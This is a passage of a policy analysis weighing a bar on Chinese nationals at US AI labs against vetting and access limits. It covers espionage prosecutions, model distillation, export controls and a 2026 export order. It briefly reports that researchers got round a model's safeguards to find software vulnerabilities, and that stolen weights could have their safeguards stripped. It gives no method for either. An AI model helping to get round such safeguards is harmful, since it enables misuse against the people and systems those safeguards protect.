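Much of the activity that worries the Select Committee is legal. Its September 2025 report *Fox in the Henhouse* counted about 1,400 papers, published over two years, that acknowledged US Defense Department funding and had Chinese co-authors. More than half involved institutions tied to China's defence research. Anyone could read the papers, and the committee's main complaint in the report was that American taxpayers had paid for research that helps the Chinese military.

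The staff of the US-China commission make the same distinction. They accept that sharing fundamental research is legal but argue that Beijing seeks it for its strategic value. Chinese programmes offer jobs and money to graduates abroad who come home, and a network of organisations encourages those who stay abroad to share what they know.

Counterintelligence can't stop Chinese students from taking their US training home, because doing so is not a crime. A bar on students could, by preventing them from getting that training. This is the best security argument for a broad student bar, and it doesn't depend on evidence of espionage. But the high share of Chinese students who stay in the United States weakens this argument more than any other.

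### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's largest effort to find and prosecute Chinese economic espionage was the China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022. In July 2020 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said his agents were opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours.

The department never published a full list of the prosecutions. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) compiled one for MIT Technology Review and found 77 cases against 148 people. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law used against Ding. Another 23 concerned what the department called research integrity, usually an academic's alleged failure to disclose Chinese funding or positions. By then, about a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. That proportion understates the strength of some cases, because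 other defendants were awaiting trial or were hackers and officials in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

Prosecutors charged several academics with crimes other than spying, and the cases collapsed. In July 2021 they dropped charges against five visiting Chinese researchers and students accused of hiding military links from visa officers. One of the five, Zhao Kaikai, was studying machine learning at Indiana University. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, over alleged failures to disclose Chinese ties.

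Critics accused the department of racial profiling, and Guo and her colleagues found that 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone doesn't prove profiling, since a programme aimed at the Chinese government would probably charge mostly Chinese people even if prosecutors were fair. The failed cases are better evidence, because they suggest that investigators treated ordinary academic links with China as signs of wrongdoing. Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who ended the programme, said he had found no bias in the prosecutions, but concluded that grouping them under one name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. FDD wants the programme restarted.

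### Little spying or little detection?

The table sorts the individual cases by who was involved and whether AI was at stake.

| Case | Chinese national? | Student? | AI secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Yes | No | Yes | Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | No, Saudi | No | Possibly | Charged with interception |
| Huang, Nvidia | No, American | No | No known loss | Allegations that he was a target |
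| Gong, missile detection | Also American | No | No | 46 months for theft |
| Ji, Chicago | Yes | Yes, at first | No | Eight years as a Chinese agent |
| Shi, Newport News | Yes | Yes | No | Six months for illegal photographs |
| Five at Camp Grayling | Yes | Yes | No | Charged with lying and destroying records |
| Zhao, Indiana | Yes | Yes | No theft alleged | Charges dropped |

None of these students was convicted of stealing AI secrets. Supporters of a bar can reply that good spies don't get caught, and this argument has some force for frontier labs. Ding uploaded files for a year and stayed at Google for months afterwards, even though Chhabria thought the trial evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A trained agent would presumably be more careful. The White House has told security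 agencies to help protect American AI, but according to Defense One it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research.

Prosecutions also miss spying that the government knows about. A company may prefer to dismiss a suspect quietly, and prosecutors may not want to reveal secret sources in court. State involvement is hard to prove even after years of work. A few days into the trial, the Justice Department abandoned a 15-year-old case against Chinese steel companies accused of stealing DuPont's secrets, as Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reported.

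However, the government did look hard for espionage at universities. The China Initiative ran for three years with strong political backing, alongside thousands of FBI investigations, and its cases against academics were mostly about paperwork. If directed espionage by Chinese academics had been common, prosecutors should have found more of it. The same inference does not apply to AI companies today, because the programme ended nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when these companies had far fewer secrets worth a spy agency's effort.

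The public record shows that insiders steal AI secrets and that China offers them a market. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how often they do it for the Chinese state, and an unknown rate of such theft isn't enough by itself to justify barring everyone of one nationality.

### Channels that need no insider

Chinese companies can learn a great deal from American models without hiring anyone who works on them. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to an existing model and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but American labs forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

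The White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation in April 2026, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. In NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation (2026), published in September, the three US security agencies accused six firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round the labs' bans on users in China.

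The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI development. Some of their evidence is hard to reconcile with their dates. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year.

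A ban on Chinese students or staff would not affect any of this. The agencies advised the labs to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they find with one another.

Distillation, however, transfers only some of a model's abilities, not its weights, and it reveals little about the chips and software used to train the model. Ding's files described such chips and software. A rival could get those details only from an insider, by hacking, or by working them out independently.

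## Would a bar by nationality protect AI secrets better than other measures?

A bar on Chinese nationals is the only measure that would keep out every spy with a Chinese passport. But a lab would lose all its honest Chinese researchers, and the bar would not stop thieves of other nationalities. Whether a bar is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how much damage one spy could do and how well the alternatives work.

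### Four measures

Governments and AI companies have four main ways to reduce insider risk, the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages.

| Measure | Whom it stops | Whom it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on Chinese nationals | All Chinese citizens, loyal or not | Everyone else, including naturalised Americans | Every honest Chinese researcher |
| Screen by past institution | People from suspect universities and employers | Spies with an unremarkable record | Honest graduates of those universities |
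| Vetting of individuals | People with suspicious contacts, finances or conduct | Well-prepared spies, and staff recruited after the check | Honest staff wrongly flagged |
| Access limits for all staff | Anyone whose job does not require the secret | The few whose job does | Slower work |

Screening by institution has supporters among those most worried about theft. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage and urges the government to blacklist complicit Chinese universities. But Chinese intelligence could easily avoid such a screen by recruiting students from other universities, since the 11 that CSET took Proclamation 10043 to cover are all on the public Entity List. The Federation of American Scientists, discussing federal research grants, also warns that a researcher whom the government rejects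 because of past affiliations still has the idea and now has a reason to seek money for it elsewhere, perhaps from a foreign military.

Access limits don't require anyone to guess who is disloyal. A lab can keep model weights on machines that block copying, require two people to approve any transfer, and record who opens which files. OpenAI already lets only cleared staff discuss certain projects and uses fingerprint scanners at some doors. After the OpenAI employee was arrested over a hidden recording device, security researchers called for tighter limits on what AI companies' staff can access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

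The labs seem to have had plenty of room to improve their security. Five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) said some OpenAI staff were raising concerns about security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that the labs have since begun hiring from American intelligence agencies. An alarm on bulk uploads might have stopped Linwei Ding's year of uploads at Google within weeks, and it would have worked equally well against an American employee.

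### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a lab employs 1,000 Chinese nationals, 2 of whom are agents of the Chinese government. Vetting catches 80 percent of agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest staff, and the lab dismisses everyone it flags. On average, it dismisses 1.6 agents and 49.9 honest people, so only about 3 percent of those dismissed are agents.

Let L be the loss that one agent causes and V the value to the lab of one honest employee.

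| Policy | Agents left | Honest staff lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 0 | 2L |
| Vet individuals | 0.4 | 49.9 | 0.4L + 49.9V |
| Bar all Chinese nationals | 0 | 998 | 998V |

Vetting is better than doing nothing if the 1.6L it saves exceeds the 49.9V it loses, so L must be more than about 31V. A full bar removes the remaining 0.4 of an agent, but the lab loses another 948 honest employees, so a bar is better than vetting only if L exceeds about 2,400V.

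If the only alternative is to do nothing, the bar is worthwhile once L exceeds 499V. The threshold is nearly five times as high when the alternative is vetting, because vetting already removes most of the agents.

More agents would lower the threshold. If 20 of the 1,000 were agents, a bar would beat vetting once L exceeded about 230V. The real number of agents is not public, and historical counts help little. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, Nowrasteh (2021) identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. That total includes spying on both government and private organisations, and it omits spies who were never identified. Nowrasteh argues that the government should take a measure against espionage only if its benefits exceed its costs.

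### Could one theft cost that much?

Advocates of a bar can reasonably think it would protect AI secrets better than other measures. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying for the research and computing that went into it, and the lab cannot take the copy back. A foreign government with a copy could remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks or weapons research.

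If an honest researcher is worth $5 million more to the lab than a replacement, the threshold of 2,400V is about $12 billion. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). A theft that cost the company a little over 1 percent of its value would therefore reach the threshold, even without counting any harm to national security.

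But L is the average loss from an agent, and most employees can't copy the weights. If only one agent in ten could copy them and the others did no harm, a theft of weights would have to cost about $120 billion. Stolen weights lose value as newer models replace them. V is also higher if a barred researcher goes to work for a Chinese lab, as some would.

Limiting access to a lab's secrets reduces L, the average loss. If L were 5,000V, a bar would be better than vetting. If the lab then restricted access enough to cut L by 60 percent, to 2,000V, vetting would be better. The same restrictions would also reduce the damage from an American or Saudi thief.

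A nationality rule that keeps Chinese staff employed but moves them away from the weights is easier to defend than a ban on employment. If each of them kept nine-tenths of their value in the new job, and the lab likewise moved people flagged by vetting instead of dismissing them, the threshold would fall from 2,400V to about 240V.

### Weaker vetting and other nationalities

Vetting may catch far fewer agents than the example assumes. George Fishman objects that Chinese intelligence recruits many people after they have entered the US. Companies face the same problem, since an employee can pass every check and agree to spy a year later. If vetting caught only 20 percent of agents, it would be better than doing nothing once L exceeded about 125V, and a bar would be better than vetting once L exceeded about 590V. Even if vetting caught nobody, a bar would be worthwhile only if L exceeded 499V.

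The case for a bar is weaker if China can respond by recruiting people of other nationalities. Suppose it replaced half of the agents it lost. One agent would then remain under the bar. If the lab instead vetted all its staff, with the same 80 percent success rate, and China again replaced half of its losses, about 0.56 of an agent would remain: the 0.4 missed at first and 0.16 among the replacements. Vetting everyone would mean more false alarms, but with 3,000 other employees the lab would lose about 200 honest people in total, compared with 998 under the bar. Since the bar would leave more spies in place and remove more honest staff, no value of L could justify choosing it over vetting everyone.

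Supporters could reply that the lab should bar Chinese nationals and vet everyone else. That would leave only 0.2 expected agents. It would beat vetting everyone only if L exceeded about 2,600V, so the choice would again depend on whether one theft could do that much damage.

### Deemed exports

American law already restricts access to some technology by nationality. If a company in the US gives a foreign national controlled technology or source code, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export, and it may require a licence. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who shows a controlled design to a Chinese colleague is treated as exporting it to China.

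Permanent residents are exempt from these rules because they count as "US persons", as International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* notes. A lab may therefore need a licence for one Chinese engineer but not for another who is a permanent resident, even if they do the same job and both have relatives in China.

Deemed exports are a particular problem for AI companies because a model can produce controlled information on request. Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in Just Security in July 2026, gives the example of an employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a biological weapon. The model's answer might contain controlled technical data, even if the model itself is not controlled.

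Chinese nationals face the strictest version of the rules. Some exceptions allow companies to share controlled technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Under the separate rules on arms exports, the government's policy is to refuse licences to share technical data with Chinese nationals.

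### The June 2026 order

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government applied a nationality rule to the best models from Anthropic, a frontier lab. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

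On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed government approval before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for all customers that evening. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

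Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). Under the US order, those without permanent residence lost access to the company's most capable models. Nearly a week later, many workers still did not know why, according to a New York Times report cited by NDTV. The order could also have shut out staff in allied countries such as Britain and Canada (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). It is not publicly known how much research this delayed.

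Kahn reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, predicted the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home. But the government lifted the order on 30 June, probably too soon for many people to change countries over it. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a Commerce Department letter that also expressly ended the licence requirement for deemed exports.

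The episode is an imperfect test of a bar on Chinese staff. The order applied to every foreign nationality, so it disrupted far more people than a rule aimed at China would have. A company would also have months to prepare for an ordinary hiring rule, whereas Anthropic had a few hours. The order also closed the models to outside customers, which makes it hard to separate the effects of losing foreign employees' work from those of the wider shutdown.

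The government was not responding to theft by an employee, either. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) reported that an anonymous source had given Semafor a further reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. The article did not report that the group had help from inside Anthropic.

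The order did show that the government can cut foreign employees off from a model within hours, without a new law. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report by The Information, a technology news site, that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected.

### Vetting according to access

Khawam and Schnabel propose vetting employees according to what they can access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, would face a review of their foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo something close to the investigation for a government security clearance, with continued checks afterwards.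 Labs would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

This plan would put the most effort where L is highest. Continued checks would also partly answer Fishman's objection about people who become spies after they are hired.

But reviewing foreign contacts could make nationality matter again. Most Chinese employees have relatives in China, and many visit them. If reviewers treated those ties as suspicious, they might flag half of the honest Chinese staff instead of 5 percent. In the invented example, vetting would then beat doing nothing only if L exceeded about 310V, and a bar would beat vetting once L exceeded about 1,250V. Khawam and Schnabel want each person's contacts and conduct to decide the outcome, so their approach would depend heavily on whether reviewers could tell an ordinary family visit from a meeting with an intelligence officer.

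California law is another obstacle, since most frontier labs are based in the state. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone there must explain the inquiry, get written permission and offer the person a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

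Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the federal government keep the sensitive information and give labs only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 had already directed security agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting. The drawback of the proposal is that an employee could lose access because of evidence that neither they nor their employer had seen, with little chance to correct a mistake.

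### National laboratories and private companies

Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee's Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, introduced in March 2025, would restrict access to the Department of Energy's national laboratories for nationals of adversarial countries. The laboratories do research on AI as well as nuclear weapons and energy. In a June 2026 letter, the senators cited department figures for the 2025 fiscal year: about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs. According to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026), they called these numbers a "systemic exposure" and asked how the department accounts for China's National Intelligence Law.

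The figures count Chinese nationals with access, not thefts, and some of that access is to unclassified research. Still, a nationality rule is more practical at a national laboratory than at a private company because the government already controls who enters. Some of the work is also secret enough that even a small risk may be unacceptable.

In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, Simon (2026) argues against excluding people by nationality. He would keep education and basic research open by default and put safeguards around clearly defined sensitive areas. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, and the AI researcher Susan Zhang have also opposed nationality limits. The Washington Post reported in October 2026 that Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, favours faster citizenship for foreign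 researchers.

Faster citizenship would free researchers from deemed-export rules and from the fear of losing a visa, which would give them more reason to stay. But it would not protect their relatives in China from threats. Labs would still need to vet new citizens and limit their access, as they would for anyone else.

### What employment law allows

A lab that barred Chinese nationals on its own initiative would probably break the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers from discriminating by national origin. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could require American citizenship without violating Title VII, as long as the requirement was not a way of discriminating by national origin. A company that hired British and Indian citizens but rejected all Chinese ones would struggle to meet that condition.

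The Immigration and Nationality Act adds protection against discrimination by citizenship status for American citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, but not for workers on H-1B visas. A lab can therefore generally refuse all visa sponsorship, but it usually can't turn away a recent permanent resident for not being a citizen.

Both laws make exceptions for national security. Under Title VII, an employer may reject someone who has not met a security requirement that a federal statute or presidential order imposes on the job. The immigration law lets employers require citizenship when another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract makes it necessary. But the Justice Department warned employers in 2023 that export controls do not authorise them to hire only citizens. General Motors paid $365,000 that year to settle claims that its export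 checks had discriminated against some non-citizens.

A broad bar would therefore almost certainly have to come from Congress or the president. Courts usually give the federal government more freedom than private employers to treat non-citizens differently, though a bar that covered permanent residents would face a stronger legal challenge. Access limits that apply to all staff avoid most of these problems, and a lab can introduce them without a new law.
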